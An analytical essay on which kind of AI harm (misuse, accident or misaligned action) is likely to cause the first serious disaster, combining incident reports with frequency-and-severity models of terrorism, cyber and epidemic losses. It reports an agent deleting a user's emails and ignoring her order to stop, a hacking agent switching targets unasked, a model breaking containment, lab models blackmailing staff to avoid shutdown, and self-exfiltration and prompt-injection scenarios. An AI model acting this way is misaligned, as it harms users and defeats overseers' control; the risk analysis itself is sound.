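# Which AI risk will cause serious harm first, and what decides the order

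## What counts as the first serious AI disaster

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, advise patients and students, and work on computers for hours without a person approving each step. A serious AI disaster would be an event in which such a system causes dozens of deaths or an enormous financial loss. People who expect one disagree about the cause. Some expect criminals or terrorists to cause it with AI's help. Others expect a plain error in a system that many people depend on, or an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people running it.

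Small cases of each kind show why the order is in dispute. In September 2026 a gang broke into the network of a group of British schools and encrypted 37 machines with ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files until the victim pays. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate*, the security firm Bitdefender investigated and concluded that a person had set the goals and an AI model had done the mechanical work.

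*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from AI. It describes a hypothetical power grid run by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. The agent does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, burns it out and causes a power cut.

Summer Yue heads alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people want) at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026 she asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest changes to her inbox and wait for her approval. Instead it deleted hundreds of her messages and kept going when she told it from her phone to stop. She had to rush to her computer and stop the process manually, as Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) recounts.

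The gang intended harm but affected only 37 machines. A single mistake by the grid agent could black out a whole region. Yue lost only some email, but her agent carried on after she told it to stop, which is the behaviour people fear most in more capable systems. Which of these becomes a disaster first depends on how many people are trying to cause harm, how much damage one failure can do, and how soon agents control systems more important than an inbox. Reasonable people could weigh these factors differently.

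### Misuse, accident and misaligned action

The simplest way to sort such cases is by who intended the harm. In misuse, a person intends the harm and uses AI to cause it. In an accident, nobody intends harm, but an AI system makes an error or people rely on it when they should not. In misaligned action, no person intends the harm either, but the system competently pursues an aim, or uses a method, that its operators do not want.

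Separating accidents from misaligned action requires looking at competence as well as intent. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats intent and competence as independent dimensions, since a model can fail at something people want or succeed at something they don't. Shah and colleagues instead base the distinction on knowledge. They call a system misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and mistaken when it did not know what its outputs would lead to. They concede that this takes a very expansive notion of "knowing", one that covers even an instinctive bias picked up in training.

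Either test can be hard to apply from outside because the result can be the same in both cases. If Yue's agent had lost track of the order to wait, emptying the inbox was an error and counts as an accident, but if it still had the order and went ahead anyway, the deletion was misaligned action.

Some harms are hard to classify as intentional or unintentional. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hoffmann (2025) sorted real incidents into these two categories and found many in between, where developers never considered the consequences or recklessly ignored foreseeable ones. She counts these as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. Under that rule, if a utility installs an untested controller to save money and blacks out a city, the harm is unintentional.

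The classes can also mix within one event. On July 30, 2026, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, published its analysis of a hacking campaign by a Chinese-speaking operator. The operator sent his agent one instruction over a messaging app and walked away, according to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*. IT Brew reported that the agent ran on the DeepSeek model through an open-source framework called Hermes Agent. It first targeted Langflow, a software product with few installations open to attack, and got stuck. It then surveyed ten families of products, searched public code for popular new exploits, weighed how severe each flaw was against how many organisations ran the product, and chose n8n instead. Nobody had asked it to switch. The attack failed. According to the security vendor Aviatrix, the agent found three vulnerable installations and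 could not get past the login on the only one that looked promising. The researchers could follow all this because the agent had mistakenly opened a file server in its own home directory.

On intent this is misuse, since a person wanted a break-in, but no person chose the target. Suppose the agent had broken into a system that a hospital relied on, and people had died. The operator might have wanted only money or access, so the deaths would count as misaligned action within a case of misuse, because they followed from the agent's choice. The same kind of break-in can happen with no criminal behind it. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mentions the OpenAI model that broke containment in July 2026 and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Shah and colleagues accept that their areas of risk overlap, and they imagine the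 reverse case, in which a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out a copy of itself.

They also allow for a fourth class, structural risk, which is harm that arises from the way many people, companies and AI systems interact and that changing any one of them would not have prevented. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) likewise treats competition between companies and between states as a separate category. For deciding what comes first, it seems more useful to treat such pressures as causes that make misuse, accidents and misaligned action more likely, though some events will then fit the classes only loosely.

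### What "first" depends on

Even two people who agree on the classes can name different firsts, because the word hides three choices.

One criterion is size. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, provides the working threshold for a serious AI disaster, which is an event in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a team from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about catastrophic outcomes, giving as examples more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. The dollar figure is the same but the death toll is 20,000 times higher, so an AI error that killed 200 people would meet the first threshold and fall far short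 of the second.

Harms that kill people meet the survey's threshold far more easily than harms that only cost money. A bad train crash can kill fifty people, while a hundred billion dollars is nearly five times the roughly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime that the FBI reported for all of 2025. Cyberattacks are therefore less likely to qualify unless they reach hospitals, power or water. The threshold also excludes some events that people would call disasters. It would exclude an AI-assisted attack with the same toll as the cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800, and which Hendrycks and colleagues use as their opening example of malicious use.

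The size of the harm may also explain part of a disagreement about AI mistakes. Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering already makes severe human mistakes extremely rare. The forecasters in the survey put errors in critical infrastructure among the likeliest sources of a major event, alongside cyberattacks. But by "severe" Shah and colleagues mean an incident that significantly harms humanity. It's consistent to think that mistakes will kill fifty people somewhere fairly soon but will almost never cause harm on that scale.

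Another choice is whether the harm must come in one event. Hoffmann points out that many harms from AI, such as the effect of AI companions on human relationships, never appear as separate incidents that a database could record. Other harms do appear as incidents, but each affects one person. eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* reports that a UN scientific panel has cited severe mental health incidents, including documented deaths, in connection with chatbots that agree with whatever the user says. If the definition allows deaths like these to be added together, the total could pass the threshold for a disaster without any single large event.

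The last choice is whether to count only recognised disasters, meaning events for which authorities and the public accept that AI was materially to blame. The standard of proof varies widely. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes any alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) states that the database does not adjudicate every claim. Hoffmann, who draws on the same database, requires a direct link between the AI system's behaviour and the harm.

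That difference mattered in practice in November 2026. Within days, failures hit Microsoft's email, US flights, JPMorgan Chase's banking services, Apple, Marriott and the classified internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA). *‘It’s not fine’* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that officials and companies blamed faulty updates and misconfigured systems, and played down the possibility that a cyberattack or AI agents were involved. However, according to *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026), sources on Wall Street and at the NSA reportedly told Congress that the updates were themselves a response to AI. AI models had been finding many security flaws, and organisations were rushing out more fixes at once than their systems could handle. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) gives much the same explanation.

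Both accounts can be true. Whether AI caused the outages then depends on the standard. The outages would count under the looser standard, because AI is plainly implicated. Under Hoffmann's, the link is doubtful, because the models found real flaws and people broke the systems while fixing them. In the same week, a gang called n0n, which security researchers describe as a heavy user of AI, leaked data it had taken from suppliers to JPMorgan. According to TechRadar's *Mastercard and Visa data leaked in breach*, the bank said the theft had no connection with its outage, which reportedly came from a software bug, though a customer who saw both headlines could understandably have linked them.

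These choices can be applied together to a hypothetical year. By March, sixty people in different countries have killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots that fed their delusions. In June, an AI controller overloads a power line during a heat wave and eighty people die. The utility blames the heat and an old transformer, and most people believe it. In October, a gang uses AI agents to shut down hospital computers, fifty-five patients die, and the police publish the agents' logs.

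If accumulated harm counts, the first serious AI disaster is the one the chatbots caused in March. If the harm must come from a single event, the first is the June blackout, which was an accident. If the public must also accept that AI played a part, the first is the October attack, which was misuse. If the threshold is a million deaths, there was no disaster that year. Even someone who knew what caused every one of these deaths would still have to choose a definition. People who argue over whether misuse or accidents will come first should check that they are using the same definition.

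### The variables that decide the order

Seven variables do most of the work in arguments about the order:

- Barriers to entry are the skill, money, materials and access that a person needs before they can do serious harm.
- The number of motivated actors is the number of people who would try if they could.
- Speed of feedback is how soon an attacker, or an AI system in training, finds out whether an attempt worked.
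- Speed of damage is how fast harm spreads, compared with the response time, which runs from the start of the damage until people detect it and stop it.
- Existing safeguards are the tests, licences, backups and emergency procedures that a field already has when AI arrives.
- Scale of use is the number of people and machines that rely on the same AI system.
- Ease of attribution is how readily investigators can establish who or what caused an event, and whether AI made a material difference.

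Low barriers, many motivated actors and fast feedback mainly raise the rate, the expected number of events of a given kind per year. In the simplest version of this, Hendrycks and colleagues say the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skill and access to make one. Fast damage mainly makes an event larger once it has begun. Wider use raises both rate and size, because more use means more errors and a shared fault reaches everyone who depends on the system. Safeguards lower both, though not always equally, since an inspection prevents failures while a backup generator only limits their effects.

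Ease of attribution, by contrast, affects only whether an event becomes a recognised disaster. A blackout kills the same number of people whether or not anyone works out that an AI controller caused it. Attribution can rest on thin evidence. Bitdefender inferred the AI model's part in the school attack largely from timing, because a complete rewrite of a failed command arrived 47 seconds after the previous attempt, no slower than the small corrections before it.

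### Why the order matters

Governments and companies can't build every defence at once, and one defence can't replace another. Hoffmann notes that better security may reduce misuse and attacks but does nothing about harm from using a working system in the wrong setting, and that testing a system's performance won't help when its human overseers fail. A government that expects terrorists to cause the first disaster will restrict access to the most capable models, but that restriction would not have protected Yue's inbox.

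Some defences against one AI risk may increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to someone who wants to do something terrible. They think alignment without this side effect is possible in principle, and that good governance, among other things, could help contain misuse. If they are right about current techniques, preparing for misaligned action first could make a misuse disaster happen sooner.

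The order also shapes what the public concludes about AI. Some forecasters in the 2026 survey expected warning events to bring protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. What those rules cover will depend heavily on what the warning looked like and whose explanation of it people believe. The November outages are a small example. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, blamed new technology running on top of very old computer systems, which is an argument for replacing those systems. Senator Mark Warner blamed the speed at which AI now finds flaws and the resulting pressure on everyone to patch at once, problems that replacing old computers would only partly address.

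## How frequency and severity together decide which event comes first

Once people agree on a threshold for what counts as a serious AI disaster, the order in which different kinds of harm reach it depends on how often each kind happens and how large it tends to be. These kinds of harm can be grouped into domains, each with its own causes and defences, such as cyberattacks, biological attacks, infrastructure errors or misaligned action. One domain might cause small losses every week and hardly ever a large one, while another causes almost no harm for decades and then kills a million people. The main difficulty is estimating each domain's frequency and severity, because simple arithmetic then gives its chance of reaching the threshold first.

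### The first-event formula

The rate of a domain i, rᵢ, is the expected number of events per year above some small minimum size. Its tail, Sᵢ(x), is the share of those events that exceed a larger size x. Their product, rᵢSᵢ(x), is the expected number of events per year that exceed x. If a domain has 20 events a year and one in a hundred exceeds x, it produces 0.2 such events a year, or one every five years on average.

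Now suppose that events happen independently and that the rates never change. Adding up rᵢSᵢ(x) over all the domains gives a total rate, Λ, for events above x from any source. The expected wait for the first of them is 1/Λ years, and the chance that none has happened by time t is e^(−Λt). The chance that the first one comes from domain i in the instant after t is e^(−Λt) multiplied by rᵢSᵢ(x). Adding this up over all possible times gives

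P(domain i comes first) = rᵢSᵢ(x) / Λ

A domain's chance of coming first is its share of the events above the threshold. If cyberattacks caused three such events a century and everything else together caused one, the first event would have a three in four chance of being a cyberattack. If the public also had to accept AI's part in the event, each domain's rate would have to be multiplied by the chance that people find out.

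In an invented example, domain A has 10 events a year that cost more than $100 million, and domain B has 0.05, or one every twenty years. Both have a Pareto (power-law) tail, so each tenfold increase in size divides the number of events above that size by a constant factor, which is 10 raised to the tail's exponent. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. A's exponent is 1.2, so events ten times larger are about sixteen times rarer. B's exponent is 0.4, so they are only about two and a half times rarer.

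| Threshold | A's events per year | B's events per year | Chance that A comes first | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.63 | 0.020 | 97% | 18 months |
| $100 billion | 0.0025 | 0.0032 | 44% | 176 years |
| $1 trillion | 0.00016 | 0.0013 | 11% | about 700 years |

Both domains stay the same in every row, so raising the threshold alone reverses the order. The two are equally likely to come first when the threshold is near $75 billion.

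### What real losses look like

Terrorism is one of the better-documented kinds of harm. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied attacks worldwide from 1968 to June 2006. Of the 9,101 attacks that killed anyone, 547 killed at least twelve people, and the death tolls of those 547 followed a power law with a tail exponent of about 1.38. (The 2.38 given in the paper is the exponent of the density curve, which is always one higher.) On that curve, attacks become about 24 times rarer each time the minimum death toll is multiplied by ten.

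The exponent varied with the weapon. For explosives, it was about 1.5, counting dead and injured together. For chemical and biological weapons, it was about 0.5, so an attack with ten times the casualties was only about three times rarer. That is a very heavy tail, but the estimate rests on only nineteen attacks. The largest is the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, and Clauset and colleagues accept that its recorded casualty count is too high.

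They also rejected the lognormal distribution, a curve whose tail eventually thins out faster than a power law's. But Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, later compared several curves on 13,274 deadly attacks and could not rule the lognormal out. They then estimated the probability of at least one attack from 1968 to 2007 as deadly as the one on New York on September 11, 2001, which killed 2,749 people in their data. The probability was about 11% with the lognormal and 30 to 35% with a power law.

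Their simplest calculation uses the same multiplication as the first-event formula. Over forty years, 994 attacks killed ten people or more. With a tail exponent of 1.4, about one in 2,600 of these should kill 2,749 or more. That gives 0.38 expected attacks of that size and a 32% chance of at least one.

Clauset and Woodard also found real cases of the trade-off between frequency and severity, which show that neither a high rate nor a heavy tail guarantees that a risk will come first. Chemical and biological attacks had a heavy tail, but they were so rare that their chance of producing an attack on the scale of September 11 was only about 2%, against 37% for explosives. International attacks made up only about 12% of the database, but their tail was heavy enough (an exponent of about 0.9) to give a 48% chance on their own.

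The figure for explosives is uncertain. Mohler (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, noted that the few dozen deadliest bombings didn't lie on the fitted line. When he fitted a separate curve to the 43 bombings that killed more than 80 people, the estimate fell from 37% to about 4%. He conceded that 40 or 50 events may be too few to estimate the tail. Still, a reasonable change in the curve cut the estimate by a factor of nine, even though explosives are one of the most common weapons in one of the best-documented kinds of violence.

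For cyberattacks, the early evidence concerned stolen personal data. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) collected 956 incidents, mostly in the United States, and measured each by the number of people whose details were lost. Above about 70,000 people, the tail exponent was 0.7. When the exponent is below one, the average size of an event is not finite. The largest event tends to grow as the record gets longer, and a few giant events account for most of the total. Even with a steady rate of attacks, doubling the length of the record should multiply the total losses by about 2.7.

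Seven years later, two of the same researchers worked with a larger dataset. In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) found that the exponent had drifted down from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, so the tail was getting heavier. They also found that breach size seemed to have an upper limit of about 200 million records, which makes the average finite again, though they expected the limit to grow by half over the next five years.

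Most thresholds for a cyber disaster are in dollars, so counts of stolen records can't be compared with them directly. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, tried to estimate how often costly events occur using insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They used a language model to group claims from the same incident, and found more than 150 incidents with several victims each. The tail exponent for the number of victims was 0.74. They assumed that the largest incident, the MOVEit breach, cost $2 billion and that costs rise in proportion to the number of victims. On those assumptions, a $200 billion event should occur about once every 206 years.

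That would put a cyber disaster worth $100 billion or more a long way off, but the figure deserves little weight. It is an average over 10,000 refits of the curve to resampled data, with a standard deviation of 621 years, three times the average. The lognormal fitted about as well and would make the largest events even rarer. The historical record, however, suggests that very large events are more common than the fitted curve implies. On that curve, events ten times the size of MOVEit should come every 28 years, but if MOVEit cost $1 billion, a catalogue of past cyber catastrophes has nine in the 28 years to 2026. Henderson and colleagues reply that 82% of the losses in that catalogue came between 1998 and 2004. Their curve may therefore hold for recent years, but this also means that the rate of very large events has changed a great deal within one generation.

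Epidemics have the longest record. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) measured the intensity of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945 as the share of the world's population each killed per year. The tail exponent was 0.71. They left out epidemics after 1945 because vaccines and treatments ended many of them, and they wanted to see how diseases behave without such measures. This gives a cleaner curve, but it describes natural outbreaks in a world with few effective medicines. Outbreaks of an engineered disease, or outbreaks treated in hospitals with modern drugs, could depart from that curve in either direction.

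Comparing the terrorism and epidemic curves gives a real version of the invented example. On the terrorism curve, attacks that kill at least a million people are about a million times rarer than attacks that kill at least fifty. The smallest epidemics on the fitted part of the epidemic curve would kill about 8,000 people a year in today's population, so practically any epidemic on that part would pass the fifty-death threshold. About one in seven would kill at a rate of a million a year. The terrorism curve is unreliable at a million deaths, which is hundreds of times beyond anything in the data, but the direction of the comparison seems right. Biological events are at the greatest disadvantage when the threshold is only fifty deaths, because they happen infrequently, while few other kinds of event would reach a threshold of a million.

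To estimate the wait for an AI disaster, the formula needs the rate of events in which AI made a material difference, and none of these rates measures that yet. On the terrorism curve, about 2.6 attacks a year killed fifty people or more, and almost none of them involved AI. If AI made a material difference in one in a hundred of these attacks, and attack sizes stayed the same, the expected wait for the first such attack would be about 38 years. If the share were one in ten, the wait would be under four years. At this threshold, that share matters far more than the second decimal place of the exponent, and no historical dataset contains it.

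### When rates change

The formula assumes constant rates, but historical rates have varied. Clauset and Woodard counted 180 deadly terrorist attacks in 1999 and 3,555 in 2006, with much of the rise due to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The yearly number of outbreaks in the epidemic record varied ninefold. Thefts of personal data grew faster than exponentially until July 2006 and then levelled off.

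In all three cases, the distribution of event sizes stayed the same, or nearly so, while the rate changed. About 8% of deadly attacks killed ten people or more, whether there were few attacks or thousands. Maillart and Sornette found the same distribution of breach sizes before and after the peak. This is a decent reason to estimate the rate and the tail separately, and to ask first how AI will change the rate.

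The frequency of events can greatly change how soon a severe one is likely. When Clauset and Woodard forecast the chance of another attack on the scale of September 11 between 2012 and 2021, their estimates ranged from 4% to 94%. Part of that spread comes from the curve used to model the severity of attacks, but most of it comes from whether they assumed 400 deadly attacks a year or 10,000. Marani and colleagues calculated that if new diseases emerged three times as often, the expected wait for an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would fall from 400 years to 127.

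AI changes the likely order only if it raises some rates faster than others. If it doubles the rates of both invented domains every year, the expected wait for a $100 billion event drops from 176 years to about six, but A's chance of coming first stays at 44% because the growth cancels out of the formula. If only A's rate doubles every year, A has about a 98% chance of coming first, and the expected wait is about seven years. No rate doubles forever, but seven years of doubling would be enough. At a threshold of $1 billion, the first event comes so soon that growth has little time to affect the order. For rarer events, the order depends more on which domain's rate is growing fastest and less on which rate is highest today.

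*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, finds that AI incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses per incident appear to be rising. A typical case in 2022 was an Air Canada chatbot inventing a refund policy, but by 2026 wrongful-death lawsuits were growing in number. Even if the rate per use is falling, the total number of incidents could be rising, because people are using AI far more. If the worst incidents are also getting worse, AI is changing the tail of the severity distribution as well as the incident rate.

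### When one event leads to another

Mohler notes that one terrorist attack tends to set off others, so attacks cluster over weeks and months. If the average rate stays the same, clustering means longer quiet periods between bursts. The first large event is then likely to come somewhat later than the formula implies, and others may follow it quickly.

Clusters that cross from one domain into another are harder to account for. The outages of November 2026 are an example, if hurried fixes for flaws that AI had found caused them. Had one of those failures killed fifty people, it would have counted as an infrastructure accident, even though fear of cyberattacks led to it. Anyone who had estimated the two domains separately would have underestimated the rate of accidents.

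A shared weakness can also turn many small losses into one large one. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), a framework for pricing the risks of software subscriptions, gives the example of a prompt injection (text that tricks an AI system into obeying an attacker) that spreads through tools many companies use. Customers whose losses would normally be separate then suffer them together. Insurers have mature methods for this kind of risk, but they need data on past catastrophes to estimate how closely the losses are linked, and no such data exist for AI. The best substitutes are data on cloud outages and faulty software updates.

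An AI system's behaviour could also change abruptly from tolerable to very bad. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, shows mathematically that when random fluctuations push a system near such a tipping point, the resulting damage can have a heavy tail. The work is theoretical, so it doesn't show whether any real system is near a tipping point. But if some are, years of modest incidents before they cross it would give little idea of the losses afterwards.

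### When small events bring defences

People react to damage, which tends to limit the harm from domains that hurt them often. During the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, companies that heard about the first victims began switching off their own computers by hand. Henderson and colleagues cite this as a reason their own forecast may be too pessimistic. They also note that models that overestimated the COVID-19 pandemic typically ignored the fact that people become more careful as deaths rise. Marani and colleagues estimate that a pandemic as intense as COVID-19 should occur about once in 59 years. Without lockdowns and other measures, it might have been up to eight times as intense, which would have made it a once-in-209-years event.

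In the invented example, this reduces the risk in domain A far more than in domain B. A causes a billion-dollar loss about every year and a half, so companies and governments get regular practice in dealing with such losses. If that practice halves A's rate, A's chance of causing the first $100 billion event drops from 44% to 28%. Nobody gets much practice with B, which may go twenty years without any event.

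Defences don't always work like this, though. Between 2007 and 2015, the number of large data breaches per year barely changed, but the largest ones grew. This suggests that whatever organisations learned was not enough to contain the worst breaches.

### Curves from before capable AI

The epidemic curve ends in 1945, the terrorism data in 2007, the breach data in 2015 and the insurance claims in 2024. No one has fitted a tail to data from a period when AI agents could choose their own targets, as the agent in the July 2026 hacking campaign did.

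Severity curves fitted to attacks from before AI may still be useful. Clauset and Woodard (2014), in *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, observe that the sizes of terrorist attacks worldwide form a surprisingly smooth pattern, even though each attack depends on accidents of time and place. If common small attacks and rare large ones follow the same pattern, data on the small ones can help estimate the risk of large ones. The pattern also held through the end of the Cold War and the spread of suicide bombing, so perhaps it would hold despite AI.

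The old exponent might still hold for attacks with guns and explosives, where the number of people within range of the weapon limits the deaths. It is less likely to hold where AI could remove what kept events small. If most cyberattacks stay small because a gang has only so many skilled people, and AI agents can replace those people, then the old exponent reflects a limit that no longer exists. Lowering A's exponent from 1.2 to 1.0 would raise its chance of causing the first $100 billion event from 44% to 76%. The breach exponent changed by that much in eight years, before AI agents played any part.

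### The first disaster and the worst

The domain most likely to cause the first disaster isn't necessarily the one that does the most harm. Which domain is likely to come first depends only on how often each domain's events are severe enough to count as disasters. Expected harm, the average loss per year over the long run, also depends on how severe those disasters are.

If no single event can cost more than $10 trillion, invented domain A causes about $5.5 billion of expected damage a year and domain B about $8.3 billion. B is worse by this measure, even though A has a 97% chance of causing the first billion-dollar event. In most years B causes no events, and half of its events cost less than $570 million. Almost all of its expected damage comes from events so rare that few people would live to see one.

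But if the largest possible event costs $1 trillion, B's expected harm falls to about $2 billion a year, well below A's. So the ranking depends on the size of the worst possible event, which is the hardest quantity to estimate from past losses. Two people who agree about all past events can still disagree about which domain is worse, because one thinks an engineered pandemic or a misaligned system could do almost unlimited damage and the other thinks something would limit the damage.

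If A is 97% likely to cause the first billion-dollar loss, then seeing A cause it is little evidence that B is safe, because A would probably have caused it even if B's tail were as heavy as the example assumes. A government that spent its whole budget on preventing a repeat would reduce the more frequent losses from A but not the larger expected loss from B.

Insurers face the same problem in practice. Selling more policies normally makes them safer, because low claims on some offset high claims on others. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that this stops working when losses have a heavy enough tail. One loss can then exceed everything else the insurer covers, and each new policy adds more to the possible catastrophic loss than to the premiums available to pay for it.

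## The case that deliberate misuse comes first

Past losses can't settle the order, because almost none of them involved capable AI. People who expect misuse to come first rely mainly on an argument about which harms become possible when. In steps, it runs like this:

1. A person with AI's help can cause a given harm with a less capable system than one that could cause it alone, because the person supplies the aim, the plan, the corrections and the physical access.
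2. AI systems become more capable over time.
3. So the assisted version of the harm becomes possible before the autonomous version.
4. People who want to do serious harm already exist, whereas a harmful aim in an AI system must first arise and then escape correction.
5. So misuse will probably cause a serious disaster before misaligned action does.

The first step is hard to dispute if the person and the AI system start with the same resources. Anyone who has a system that could shut down a hospital's computers on its own can tell it to do so, as long as it obeys. A weaker system might also be enough if the person notices when it gets stuck and corrects it. But an AI agent working inside a company may already have the passwords and computing power that an outside criminal would have to steal, so it could need less skill than the criminal's system to do the same damage.

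The fourth step compares malicious people, who we know exist, with AI systems that might cause a disaster on their own. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, takes both risks seriously in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. In Anthropic's experiments, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled its shutdown button, and other developers' models often did the same. So harmful behaviour does arise, at least in the laboratory, but to cause a disaster it would also have to survive training and monitoring meant to remove it. Amodei rejects the claim that something will go wrong by default. He is less hopeful about malicious people, and expects that if many of them get an easy way to kill millions, one will use it sooner or later.

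The scope of the conclusion depends on what counts as misuse. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a study for the Center on Long-Term Risk, includes any existential catastrophe caused by people's decisions about AI, and rates war as the biggest threat. With a definition that broad, a single air strike planned with AI could cause fifty deaths and count as misuse. Most people who argue that misuse comes first mean misuse by criminals, terrorists and hostile states.

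### The few who would do it

In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a world where physics let anyone make a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He thinks people there would destroy many cities, some out of hatred or for extortion, some because of delusions, and some just to see what happened.

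Bostrom argues that a person picked at random has a tiny chance of wanting to do this, so once enough people have the means, somebody will. He calls the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves "the apocalyptic residual". None of them has to be especially capable. In his story, hundreds of people with one bomb each might end civilisation, though no single bomber could.

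A weapon that is harder to make can be as dangerous as an easier one if it is more destructive. Bostrom considers a bomb that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build. Most cities would probably survive that, although a group like Aum Shinrikyo would become much more dangerous. If the same five people could make a disease in a year that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be gone within a few years.

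Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. With a threshold of fifty deaths, the same reasoning requires much less destruction. The first moderately easy bomb set off in a city would pass that threshold. Bostrom treats whether such a technology is coming as an open question, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it isn't.

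Amodei fears that AI will "break the correlation between ability and motive" by giving a disturbed loner an expert's abilities. Mass killing takes both motive and ability, and he suspects that people who have one usually lack the other. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality and a promising career to lose. There are rare exceptions, such as Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years as the Unabomber.

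If he is right, the danger grows faster than the number of people able to act. Nobody knows the real figures, but here is an invented example. Suppose 10,000 experts could release a plague, and each has a one in 100 million chance of trying in a given year. We would expect one attempt every 10,000 years. Now suppose AI gives the same ability to 10 million ordinary people, each with a one in 10 million chance of trying. The number of people able to release a plague has risen a thousandfold, but we would now expect about one attempt a year, which is ten thousand times as many.

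Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that when AI leaders are asked in private which AI risk worries them most, almost all name a pathogen that spreads too quietly and quickly to stop. The article calls this plausible but not likely.

*Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an Overcoming Bias blog post replying to Bostrom, asks for evidence that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computers. People in technology often warn of this trend, but the post's author had never seen a data series that showed it for any of these. The complaint is fair, because a steady rise in the harm done by the deadliest small groups would be good evidence for the misuse argument. The terrorism record shows no such rise, since the distribution of death tolls stayed about the same for decades. Amodei could reply that the record covers years in which the ability to do such harm was still scarce.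 That is true, but his case then rests on a forecast about AI.

### What security specialists see

People who investigate cyberattacks reach a similar conclusion from their work. In November 2026 the Financial Times interviewed several of them for an article that the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 relayed. Two months earlier, Amodei had warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, was among those who said such scenarios distract from the criminals and states already using AI. He thinks the situation is not as bad as people like to imagine but "worse than most people realise".

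Lee's strongest evidence concerns the equipment that runs factories, power stations and water systems. Attacks on it used to need rare expertise and months of costly planning. Before the United States and Israel used the Stuxnet virus against Iran's nuclear programme in 2009, they spent years preparing and built a replica of the Iranian centrifuge system to test it on. Because such attacks were difficult, owners often left the equipment poorly protected. Lee says hacking groups can now use a language model to analyse the equipment manuals and past accidents.

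This is an example of the assisted version of a harm, because the group already has the aim and AI does the work of a specialist it could never hire. Attacks on such machinery are also the cyberattacks most likely to reach the fifty-death threshold. *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, another Romanian account of the article, published by Adevărul, reports specialists' warnings that these attacks could cost lives.

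Other figures in the article make AI's effect look smaller. Charl van der Walt, head of security research at Orange Cyberdefense, counts cases in which hackers steal data to sell or hold for ransom. His team recorded about 1,500 in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025, growth of roughly 36% a year, and then 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. At that pace, 2026 would end about 41% above 2025, only slightly faster growth than before. Some of those attacks may have used AI tools, but none was an automated attack run by AI.

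The same figures provide some of the data on small groups that critics say nobody has. Between 2020 and 2025, the number of active extortion gangs rose from 33 to 114, while the number of attacks per gang rose only from about 45 to 62. Van der Walt attributes the growth to factors such as digitalisation, more professional criminals and cryptocurrency. His count stops in September, before that autumn's surge in AI-assisted attacks. TechRadar's *We are too busy currently* reports that during the surge, one gang told a company trying to pay its ransom to wait because the gang was too busy.

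Specialists like these are in a good position to judge what criminals do, but less so to judge misaligned action, which would probably show up first inside an AI company and never enter a count of extortion cases. The most pressing danger today also may not be the first to kill fifty people.

### How much human help is worth

Even if AI can help people cause a particular harm before it can cause that harm on its own, attackers may not be the first to have a system capable of helping. Companies run their newest models internally before anyone else can use them, and a misaligned model could act there from its first day. An attacker has to either wait for a model's release and get around its safeguards, steal a copy, or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter.

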